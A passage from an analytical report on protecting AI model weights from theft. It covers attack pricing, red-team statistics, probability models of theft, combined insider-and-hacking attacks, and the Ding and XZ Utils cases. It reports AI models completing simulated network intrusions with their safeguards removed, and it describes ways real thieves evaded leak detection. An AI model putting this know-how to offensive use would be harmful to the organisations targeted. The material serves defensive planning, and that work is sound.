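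The requirement also has to state what the price covers. For the example developer, it might read: "An attacker starting outside the network must spend at least $1 million on one complete attempt along any path, with labor at $200 an hour and tools at this year's prices." The path the testers found costs $300,000, so the developer fails and has to close that path or make it more expensive. Without the stated assumptions, the developer could pass by raising the hourly rate or by quoting the cost per success instead of per attempt.

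A requirement can also specify the attackers' skill and planning time instead of a cost. In a keynote on checking whether systems survive attacks, Sanders gives the example of a message-passing system that must keep all its critical functions under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning. Such a requirement avoids arguments over wages and can be tested more directly, but it depends on what counts as a Class-A team.

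Neither form of this measure shows how likely an attack is. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) separates a program's security *strength*, the expected cost of finding a flaw in it, from the *risk* its user faces, which depends on other things such as the number of potential attackers. Two developers with the same minimum price could face very different risks.

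### What a failed red team proves

Suppose the example developer closes the path and hires testers again. They work for 60 *team-weeks* (a team-week is one team of five working for a week) and never get the dummy file out. At $200 an hour per tester, this costs $2.4 million.

If successes come at a constant average rate of *r* per team-week, the chance of seeing none in 60 team-weeks is e^(−60*r*). This chance falls to 5 per cent when 60*r* is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/60, or one success every 20 team-weeks. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one success, but the true rate could be lower, or even zero.

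An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, which is 20 teams of five for 52 weeks, or 1,040 team-weeks. At the upper bound on the success rate, the operation would succeed 52 times on average, so the clean test offers almost no assurance against it. Even if the true rate were ten times lower, at one success every 200 team-weeks, it would succeed about five times on average, and the developer's test would have had a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing.

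To keep an OC4 operation's chance of any success to 10 per cent, attacks must succeed on average no more than about once in 9,900 team-weeks. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take nearly 30,000 team-weeks of testing without a success, at a cost of about $1.2 billion. No developer will pay for that test, so a claim that a system can stop OC4 has to rest partly on other evidence, such as an analysis of its design.

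The constant rate is a simplification. If a path takes ten weeks to work through, 15 four-week tests will miss it, although they total 60 team-weeks. A single team that stays for 60 weeks also learns as it goes, so its chance of success probably rises. The bound applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers, with the same starting access and restrictions.

The developer can learn more from a failed test by looking at how far the testers got. If they reached the weight store six times in the 60 team-weeks, reaching it takes about ten team-weeks, or $400,000, and exfiltration is the only step whose cost has not been measured. The developer could then start the next team at the store and spend the whole budget on exfiltration.

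### RAND's objection to pricing attacks

RAND's reason for distrusting price as a guide to what states can do has four parts:

1. Analysts price an attack by what it would cost to develop or buy from scratch, such as $500,000 for a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser.
2. Leading state agencies already have tools and infrastructure of this kind, and they routinely develop more.
3. They can use the same tool many times.
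4. One more attack therefore costs them only the extra, or *marginal*, cost, which is far below the full cost.

Suppose the cheapest remaining path to the example developer's weights needs a software flaw that costs $2 million to find, servers and false identities that cost $500,000, and $400,000 of work on the developer's own network. The total cost is $2.9 million, so the developer meets its $1 million minimum. A state that already has the flaw, the servers and the identities would pay only $400,000.

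Reusing a tool has a cost, because each use may expose it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer discovers the $2 million flaw during the attack, the state loses $200,000 on average, which brings the cost of the attack to $600,000. Better detection raises that figure. But a state that can stay hidden for months may face only a 1 per cent chance of exposure, which adds $20,000. It may also think a leading model is worth losing one flaw.

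Another reply is that attackers cannot do some of the work in advance. Learning how this developer's network is arranged, or which of the 40 people with access might take a bribe, does not help them attack any other target. The developer can add to this work by using customised security tools. Schechter and Smith argue that these are the most effective, because thieves can buy a standard product and practise against it, but also the most expensive.

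A proponent of work factor could also measure it in people's time instead of dollars. A state has a limited number of experts, and those working on this developer cannot work on another target. Even if an OC4 operation spent its whole $10 million on staff, its 1,040 team-weeks would cost about $9,600 each, less than a quarter of what the example developer pays its testers. A developer that divided $10 million by its testers' rate would prepare for 250 team-weeks, when the operation has about four times as many.

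These replies make the measure usable against states, but they don't justify using the full price of an attack. The developer should assume that a state already has every tool it could have prepared, and count only the work this target requires. The full price is a better, though imperfect, guide to security against a criminal group that has to buy its tools. Schechter noted in 2002 that a $1,000 attack could pay for itself on $100 targets if the thief spread the cost over ten or more thefts, so RAND's point also applies to criminals who attack many companies.

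### How quickly a price goes out of date

The hours a red team logs depend on the tools its members had at the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has measured how AI changes those hours. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, or $4,000 at the example developer's rate. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts the following month.

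That network was weakly defended, and AISI later built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest, which has stronger controls and no planted attack route. The table combines these results with the run counts from Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

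| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network. The range took five months to build, and AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to last much longer.

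The test measured labour much better than exposure. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. The network was small and had no cloud services. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login details. This put them in much the same position as the example developer's testers, who started with a foothold. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

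Safeguards on commercial models delay attackers, but perhaps not for long. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, got as far on "The Last Ones" as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. Anyone can run a model with public weights without its developer's monitoring. Meserole (2026), who heads an industry-funded group of leading AI developers, told the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that thinly defended targets that were once not worth a skilled attacker's effort will probably become worth attacking. He also argued that the models' cyber abilities follow a long-running trend and should not have surprised anyone.

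The example developer can test how much its estimate depends on labour. The adjusted $300,000 consists of $180,000 for 900 hours of work and $120,000 of other costs. If a model did 80 per cent of the work at a twentieth of the price, the total would fall to about $163,000. The factor of 20 is a guess, although $168 is less than a twentieth of the $4,000 that a human expert would cost on AISI's easier network.

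Attacks would also become faster. In the earlier response calculation, a remote intruder took 48 hours to get from the foothold to the weight store. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. If an intruder matched that at the example developer and shrank the weight file tenfold, staff who noticed the foothold at once would have about seven and a half hours to stop the theft, and they need six to respond.

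A minimum price therefore needs an expiry date. The developer might re-estimate the price of its cheapest attack paths every three months and whenever a much stronger model appears, using testers who have the best models available. It should also prefer defences that require something other than skilled labour from the attacker. For example, under the 10-megabit cap on the weight store's outgoing traffic, a full-size copy would take more than nine days to leave, however cheaply the thief got in.

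## Estimating the probability of theft

A developer can know what an attack would cost without knowing how likely a theft is this year. In company security, the best-known model for estimating this likelihood is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and splits it into parts that an analyst can estimate separately.

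### From attempts to a yearly chance

*Threat event frequency* is how often someone acts in a way that could cause a loss, and *susceptibility* is the chance that such an act does cause one. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Terminology 101*, which calls susceptibility "vulnerability", multiplies the two to get the frequency of losses. Multiplying that frequency by the size of a loss gives the average loss per year.

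Suppose the example developer faces four serious attempts a year on its weights, each with a 5 per cent chance of success. This is slightly below the 6 to 8 per cent that the attack tree gave for a single path, because some attackers will be less able. The developer should expect 0.2 thefts a year, or one every five years. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95^4, or 18.5 per cent. The FAIR Institute treats one loss in 20 years as a 5 per cent chance in the next 12 months. This conversion is nearly exact for rare events but not for common ones. At a 30 per cent success rate, the developer would expect 1.2 thefts a year, and the chance of at least one would be 76 per cent.

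If a theft cost the developer $100 million, the average loss would be $20 million a year. FAIR counts six forms of loss to the company: productivity, response, replacement, fines, reputation and competitive advantage. If a thief used the model to harm other people, the harm would count only if it led to a fine, a lawsuit or lost customers for the developer. A developer that set its security budget this way would underspend for the reason IAPS gave.

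Analysts can break the parts down further. The number of attempts depends on how often attackers come into contact with the asset and on the chance that they then act, which in turn depends on how they judge the value, the effort and the risk. Susceptibility depends on how the attacker's capability compares with the strength of the defence, and FAIR places both on a percentile scale of all attackers. If the developer's attackers are spread evenly between the 50th and 100th percentiles, a defence at the 97.5th percentile lets 5 per cent of them through. Lowering that to 0.5 per cent requires a defence at the 99.75th percentile. Probably no expert could tell those two defences apart, so analysts should probably stop at a higher layer, as FAIR allows.

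### From a target to a requirement

Suppose the developer's board will accept a 2 per cent chance of theft a year, and there are four serious attempts a year. The security requirement is then that each attempt has at most a 1 − 0.98^(1/4), or about 0.5 per cent, chance of success. This is a tenth of the old rate, and would reduce the chance of theft over five years from 64 per cent to about 10 per cent.

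The board sets the target of a 2 per cent chance of theft per year, because the arithmetic works for any target. If a theft would cost the company $100 million, that target means an average loss of $2 million a year, which a large company might tolerate. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm to the company and everyone else, the same target means an average of $200 million of harm a year, and it looks lax.

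Nobody could confirm a rate of one in 200 directly, because by the reasoning used for failed red team tests, that would take about 600 attempts without a success. The developer can make the requirement easier to check by dividing the attack into steps. Suppose half of attackers get into the network, a quarter of those reach the weight store and 40 per cent of those get the file out. Then 5 per cent of attackers steal the weights. If the developer cuts each of the last two figures to one in ten, the rate falls to 0.5 per cent. A red team could test each of those two steps with about 30 attempts, starting from a foothold in the network for the first and from inside the weight store for the second.

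### Ranges instead of single figures

The figures of four attempts a year and a 5 per cent success rate are estimates. Suppose the developer's experts think it could face anywhere from one to 16 attempts a year, each with a 1 to 25 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the yearly chance of theft ranges from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

| Attempts a year | 1% succeed | 5% succeed | 25% succeed |
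|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 18.5% | 68.4% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 56.0% | 99.0% |

If all nine combinations are equally likely, the average is 32 per cent, well above the middle estimate of 18.5 per cent, because the high estimates are further from it than the low ones. Even if the experts could narrow each input to within a factor of two, the estimated chance of theft would still range from 5 to 57 per cent.

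Analysts usually do this with a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from each range, calculates the result for each draw and shows how the results are spread. They also have to decide which values within a range are more likely. One common choice is the PERT distribution, whose average is the sum of the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, divided by six. For the developer's inputs, that gives 5.5 attempts and a 7.7 per cent success rate. If the two are independent, the developer should expect 0.42 thefts a year, twice the figure from the single estimates. The Open Group, an industry body that publishes a version of FAIR as a standard, used to have analysts rate their confidence in the most likely value, but now has them choose a distribution that reflects that confidence.

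The required success rate per attempt also changes. If one, four and 16 attempts are equally likely, it has to be about 0.3 per cent to keep the average chance of theft at 2 per cent. To keep the chance at 2 per cent even in a year with 16 attempts, it has to be 0.13 per cent. The developer should state whether it means 0.5, 0.3 or 0.13 per cent, since the strictest is four times as demanding as the original 0.5 per cent.

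### Updating on evidence

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities affect others. Evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of the others. A small network for the example developer has three quantities: the success rate, the outcome of each attempt, and whether anyone notices a theft.

Suppose the developer starts by treating success rates of 1, 5 and 25 per cent per attempt as equally likely. With four attempts a year, the average chance of theft over a year is 30 per cent. Two years pass, with four attempts in each and no known theft. All eight attempts would fail 10 per cent of the time if the true rate were 25 per cent, and 92 per cent of the time if it were 1 per cent. After weighting the three rates by how well they fit this record, the developer's estimate for the next year falls to 13.5 per cent.

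That calculation assumes the developer would have noticed any theft. If it would notice only half of them, two years without a detected theft are weaker evidence, and the estimate falls only to 20 per cent. Participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that many leading AI companies have security closer to that of a university or a start-up, which leaves them open to undetected compromises. Such a developer can learn little from having detected no thefts until it improves its detection.

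### Models of AI-assisted attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) explains the method behind the nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks mentioned earlier. SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, produced the work with its partners. Each model is a Bayesian network that takes as evidence an AI system's scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

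To estimate the chance of success, the researchers list the ATT&CK tactics an attack requires. Experts estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming the previous one has worked, and the model multiplies these chances together. This avoids the error of treating linked steps as independent. The researchers rejected attack trees because a tree drawn for one network would not represent a whole class of targets and would need too many estimates. That objection doesn't apply to a developer modelling only itself.

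The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed the results in a workshop and estimated again. One risk model needed 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used a language model playing five invented experts to supply the figures for the other eight risk models. On the one risk model that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimate of the extra risk from AI was sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's.

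The modeled risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. One of the two exceptions was espionage by a top-priority state operation, the scenario closest to weight theft, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts estimated that AI tools would slightly hinder such skilled attackers. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The fall may therefore reflect how the estimates were made more than how AI affects espionage.

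Murray and colleagues recommend their figures for comparisons but advise against using the exact values for decisions. They also left out how defenders might respond. An analyst could apply the same structure to weight theft by replacing the damage in dollars with a complete copy of the weights outside the company. For the example developer, two state groups making two attempts each would give the four attempts a year, and the three steps used above would give the success rate. The developer would still have to find people able to estimate these numbers.

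### Forecasts of weight theft

The most detailed public forecast is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean adapts RAND's levels so that a developer meets a level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal its weights within two months. This leaves the attacker a 5 per cent chance of success, the same as for the example developer. A developer that only just met the level and faced six such attempts in a row would have a 26.5 per cent chance of losing its weights within a year.

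The table gives some of Dean's estimates for "OpenBrain", an invented name for the leading US company.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security level for weights | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5 |
| Size of the weights, terabytes | 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Staff with access to key research secrets | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Of those, spies or people under coercion | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

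In the scenario, China steals the company's best model in early 2027. Dean does not calculate a yearly probability for this, and relies partly on polls of security professionals. In November 2024, 21 of 27 agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's weights before 2030. They were asked only whether theft was more likely than not, so the result does not mean a 78 per cent chance of theft. An even chance over five years is about 13 per cent a year for all US companies together, or about 3.4 per cent a year for each if four companies were equally exposed. The respondents were attending workshops on AI security, so they may worry about it more than others in their profession.

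A second poll, of ten people in January 2025, put the chance that the US government would learn of such a theft within a month at 46.9 per cent. Dean raises this estimate and assumes in the scenario that the government does find out. The same group estimated a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers in a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government selected them to avoid this. That implies a rate of about 0.36 per cent per person. Dean assumes that the rate starts at 0.5 per cent, based on a rough rate of spies in the Manhattan Project, the wartime US atomic bomb programme, and peaks at 1 per cent.

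The example developer can use these rates in its calculation. Suppose 40 employees can read the weights, and each of them, if compromised, has a one in four chance of getting a copy out within a year. The chance of theft by this route is then 3.5 per cent at the poll's rate and 9.5 per cent at Dean's peak, so insiders alone would put the developer over its 2 per cent target. To meet the target at the peak rate, the developer would have to cut a compromised employee's chance of success to about one in 20, even if it faced no other kind of attack.

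Some of Dean's forecast can now be compared with events. The Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. If that is right, it roughly matches Dean's estimates of 2.7 for December 2025 and 3.3 for December 2026. Attackers' tools may have improved faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that by the end of 2026 AI could complete half of the hacking tasks that take five top professionals five hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was finishing AISI's 20-hour simulated attack more often than not. Five people would need four hours for that attack if they divided the work perfectly, although the simulated network was weakly defended. The lack of a confirmed theft by December 2025 doesn't count against the forecast, because the theft Dean predicted comes later.

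### No thefts to calibrate on

Insurers can check an estimate of car thefts against thousands of claims, but nobody can do that for model weights. Suppose five leading developers have each gone three years without a theft. Those fifteen developer-years are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a yearly chance of theft of up to 18 per cent per developer, almost exactly the example developer's starting figure. If only half of thefts are ever discovered, the limit rises to 33 per cent.

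General records of AI incidents contain little data on model theft. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) sorts 133 incidents from a public database into nine categories, to give simulations like the one above a standard list of threats. Misuse, unreliable outputs and supply chains account for 124 of the incidents, which leaves nine for the other six categories, only one of which includes model theft. Murray and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary cyberattacks, because attackers rarely report their failures and companies can report only the attacks they detect.

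### Scores that hide the difference

Because the data are so weak, many organisations avoid numbers and use a *risk matrix*, a table that turns ratings of likelihood and severity into a priority such as "high" or "medium". *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that this can make matters worse. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of risks, for example fewer than one in ten, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. If the example developer's matrix had a lowest band of "under 20 per cent a year", it would rate an 18.5 per cent chance of theft the same as a 2 per cent chance, and so would not show the tenfold improvement.

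A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the next band up starts at 20 per cent, and "major" covers any loss from $50 million to $500 million. A 21 per cent chance of losing $50 million would rank above a 19 per cent chance of losing $450 million, although the expected loss from the second is about eight times larger. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix from a military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. Cox finds that when rare events tend to be the severe ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Theft of weights is probably rare and severe compared with theft of passwords, so a developer that ranked both on one matrix could make worse decisions than it would by chance.

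### Attackers who choose their moment and target

Cox's other criticism, that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer if the factors are linked, applies to numbers as well as ratings. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula that has the same form as FAIR's and underlies several methods for protecting US infrastructure from terrorists. Suppose three of the four attempts a year against the example developer come from criminals, who succeed 1 per cent of the time and cause a $20 million loss, and one comes from a state, which succeeds 17 per cent of the time and causes a $500 million loss. The average success rate is still 5 per cent and the average loss is $140 million, so the formula gives $28 million a year. The correct figure is $85.6 million, which is higher because the attacker who succeeds most often also does the most damage.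 Analysts can avoid this error by calculating the expected loss from each attacker separately, and FAIR requires them to define a specific scenario first.

The harder problem is that attackers respond to the defence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, point out that an attacker's chance of success depends partly on patience. Suppose an attempt on the example developer has a 1 per cent chance of success on nine days out of ten, but a 41 per cent chance on the tenth, because a newly published flaw is still open or the night shift is short of staff. The average is still 5 per cent. The yearly chance that at least one of four attackers succeeds is the 18.5 per cent calculated earlier if they strike at random, but 88 per cent if they all wait for a bad day. The requirement therefore has to cover the worst days, for instance by cutting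 the weight store off from the network until staff have installed an urgent update.

Attackers can also do research before choosing a target. In Brown and Cox's example, a terrorist can attempt attack A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. An analyst who expects the attacker to choose the better odds would defend only against B. But an attacker who learns in advance that B would fail will try A instead.

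| What the attacker can find out first | Defender protects only B | Defender protects both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's experts could be right about the 30 and 60 per cent and still recommend the wrong defence, because they don't know what the attacker will learn. Brown and Cox suggest listing what the attacker might learn and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means protecting both. In a 2008 paper, Cox favours models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and picks the defence that does best against that response. The same applies to an attacker who checks which of the example developer's three suppliers has an open flaw before choosing a way in.

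### What is left for the numbers to do

Defenders of these models reply that an honest wide range is better than a single guess or a coloured box. Murray and colleagues add that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. Published numbers also let readers find mistakes. For example, Dean says that stealing research secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the figures given, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion.

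Another reply is that experts can learn to be *calibrated*, so that events they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten. They could practise on questions whose answers can be checked, such as how many staff will fall for a test email, and the developer could give more weight to those who do well. Nobody can check whether that skill carries over to state espionage. Murray and colleagues' experts varied widely in how well their stated uncertainty matched their distance from the group's view, and one estimated AI-assisted risk at a third of the figure without AI. Brown and Cox's example also shows that calibration doesn't help with information that only the attacker has.

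A developer often needs to know only which of two measures is better, and that comparison is more reliable than the absolute figures. Suppose one measure would cut the success rate of attempts to a fifth, and another, such as keeping the location of the weights secret, would halve the number of attempts. The first gives a lower chance of theft in all nine cells of the earlier table, so the developer can choose it without knowing which cell is right. This can still go wrong when, as in Brown and Cox's table, the better defence depends on what the attacker can find out. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison for an attacker who waits for a day when defences are weak and for one who looks for the weakest supplier, and treat the choice as settled only if the same measure is better each time.

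## Attacks that combine hacking, people and suppliers

Most of the example developer's measures each address one kind of attack. Staff report bribes, a reviewer approves suppliers' software, and alarms go off when too much data leaves the network. A *blended attack* is one operation that combines cyber, human, physical or supply-chain vectors, as when a bribed employee helps a hacker.

In a blended attack, success at one step makes a later step cheaper or more likely to work. An engineer's knowledge of the network, for example, is worth far more to a thief who can already break into computers than to one with no technical skill. An attack that uses several vectors is not necessarily blended. If a crime syndicate sends deceptive emails to the developer's staff, gives up, and then offers an engineer money, it has made two separate attempts, and the formula for repeated attempts covers them.

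Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their 44 vectors as individual techniques and expect a real campaign to combine several from different categories, in sequence or in parallel. RAND's 2024 scores also cover each vector separately. The categories don't help much in finding these combinations, because some group vectors by target, others by method or by the access an attacker needs.

Scoring the chains directly would take too long. The 44 vectors make 1,892 ordered pairs, which would need 9,460 scores across the five attacker classes, and chains of three steps would need almost 400,000. An analyst therefore has to look for the few combinations that matter at a particular company.

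### A path that crosses the branches

The example developer's attack tree has three ways to reach the weight store: remote intrusion, a recruited employee who can read the weights, and a supplier. The syndicate could instead recruit an employee who can't read the weights to help an outside intruder reach the store. This gives it more people to approach, because at least 560 of the 600 people who can read the training code can't read the weights. The developer's strictest rules cover only the 40 people who can read the weights. The tree and its figures are invented.

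| Step | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit an employee without access to the weights | $100,000 | 0.5 |
| Reach the store with the employee's help | $100,000 | 0.6 |
| Move the file out | $100,000 | 0.4 |
| Whole path | $300,000 | 12% |

This path is cheaper for the thief and more likely to succeed than any in the original tree, where the lowest cost was $400,000 and the highest chance of success was 8 per cent. A thief who stops paying when a step fails would spend an average of $180,000 per attempt and $1.5 million per success, compared with $3.4 million per success for remote intrusion.

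Much of the advantage comes from the combination. An unaided intruder with a foothold has a 0.3 chance of reaching the store. If the employee provided only the foothold, the path would succeed 6 per cent of the time instead of 12, so the employee's further help accounts for half of the path's success rate.

With the new path, an attacker who tries everything has a 24.4 per cent chance of stealing the weights, up from 17.7 per cent. An OC3 operation with $1 million to spend has at best a 21.0 per cent chance, up from 13.8 per cent. Exfiltration is still on every path, so halving its chance of success still halves the total. But preventing the recruitment of the 40 readers now cuts the chance of theft by only about a sixth, compared with about a third in the original tree, because a syndicate that can't bribe a reader can bribe someone else. The developer's rule that the 40 must report outside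 offers should therefore cover all 600.

### What each method shows of this path

| Method | What it shows | What it misses | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility scores | Bribery and intrusion, each with a score | That the bribe makes the intrusion easier | Score each step again for an attacker who has completed the one before |
| Asset list | The weights and the 40 people who can read them | The recruit, who holds no copy | Add everyone who could help another person gain access |
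| Attack tree | Any path the analyst draws | This path, if each branch covers one kind of attack | Ask what success in each branch would give an attacker in the others |
| Attack graph | Routes through the network from a given account | Help that does not depend on the network's settings | Run the software from an account in each group of staff |
| Technique catalogue | The steps on computers | The recruitment, and the link between steps | Test whole sequences as well as single techniques |
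| Design basis threat | One attacker with both an insider and hacking tools | This path, if each test scenario uses one ability | Require scenarios that use several abilities together |
| Attack cost | The $300,000, once someone has listed the path | The price of recruitment, since testers can't bribe staff | Give testers a volunteer employee and estimate the bribe separately |
| Probability model | The path, if it has its own scenario | The path, if hackers and insiders are separate scenarios | Add a scenario, and count each attempt in only one |

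Scoring the paths separately understates the risk. Each of the four paths succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, so each would score 1 on RAND's scale, which RAND treats as likely infeasible. An attacker with the resources to try all four has a 24 per cent chance of success, which would score 2.

Grading the tree's leaves by attacker class has a similar problem. Suppose the developer improves its security so that it takes an OC4 attacker to recruit one of the 40 readers or to reach the store without inside help. The three original paths are then all graded OC4. But if a syndicate can still recruit one of the other 560 and get in with that person's help, the root stays at OC3. A developer that omits this path from the tree would report a security level it hasn't reached.

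An analyst can repair an attack tree with little work by asking how success in each branch would help an attacker in each of the others. Three branches give six questions, such as how control of a supplier would help someone recruit an employee. The analyst adds a path only if the answer changes a cost or a probability. RAND's nine categories would give 72 questions, which two or three people could work through in a day or so.

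A design basis threat works best for combined attacks because it starts with one attacker and lists everything that attacker has. The example developer's statement already includes an insider, three kinds of software tool and influence over a supplier. But the security team would still miss a combined attack if it wrote separate scenarios for bribery, hacking and a tampered product, even though together they would use every entry in the statement.

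In a probability model, the size of the error depends on how many attackers find the combined path. If all four attackers that the developer expects each year used it, the yearly chance of theft would be 40 per cent instead of 18.5.

### The engineer who copied Google's files

These methods can be tried on real cases, such as that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on the software for Google's AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

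The 2024 indictment, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested*, alleges that he hid the theft by changing the format of the material before uploading it, which evaded Google's system for detecting leaks, and by letting a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. The verdict did not depend on each of these allegations.

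The case combined legitimate access, a technical trick and another person's help with a door, but it involved no outside hacker or supplier. An asset list would have identified the material and its readers, but not which of them would steal it. The example developer's volume alarm would not have gone off. Even if each of the 2,000 pages were a 1-megabyte image, the total would be 2 gigabytes, or 4 per cent of the daily amount that triggers it.

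The case also shows a weakness in the rule that staff report outside offers within two days. Ding's uploads allegedly began on 21 May 2022, and the emails offering him a senior post at a Chinese start-up arrived around 13 June, so a report would have come about three weeks too late. The rule also depends on the thief to report his own offer. It does work against recruiters who approach several people, if one of them is honest and reports the approach.

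Comparing badge records with login records would have had a better chance of detecting the attack. Building security keeps the first and the network team keeps the second, and neither looks odd alone. But a badge opening a door in California while its owner's account logs in from abroad is an obvious mismatch. The example developer could compare the two sets of records every day for staff who can read its sensitive files, and test the comparison by having one employee lend a badge to another.

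The Ding case is better evidence about insiders in OC3 than about state operations in OC4. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit China's government. The seven trade-secret counts stood.

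Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* summarises the ruling as finding former Google engineer Linwei Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At sentencing, the same judge called it systematic and brazen, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and gave Ding 12 months less a day. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. The lesson for a defender is the same under either description, because a thief with no great skill copied files for about a year.

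### The XZ Utils back door

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it, and over the next two years or so gained enough trust to publish new versions. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who ran the project to accept more help. Two versions released in February and March 2024 contained a back door that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service.

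Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, reported the back door on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. He found it while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the affected versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux, so the back door did far less harm than it could have.

The XZ Utils operation depended on people at the start and on software at the end. The example developer's tree treats compromising a supplier as a single step, at $100,000, which would hide the long human part. The tree might not cover the case at all, because the developer thinks of its three suppliers as companies with contracts, and it has no contract for XZ Utils. The developer can fix this by listing every program on the machines that can reach the weight store and finding out who can publish new versions of each.

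Checking digital signatures would not have caught this attack, because the tampered updates did come from the project. The developer's 14-day wait before installing updates would also have been too short, since the first affected version was 34 days old when Freund reported it and the second was 20 days old. A 35-day wait would have been long enough, but it would have left known flaws open for five weeks. The list of permitted destinations would still have applied to an intruder who got in this way, unless the back door also gave control of the machine that enforces the list.

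The case also fits badly into RAND's classes and the developer's threat statement. An operation that lasts for years is as persistent as OC5, but this one may have needed only a few people and little money. The developer's statement describes an attacker who persists for six months, so a scenario writer who followed it would have ruled the operation out. The statement should list persistence separately, so that the developer can raise it without also raising the attacker's budget.

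### Mythos and the contractor

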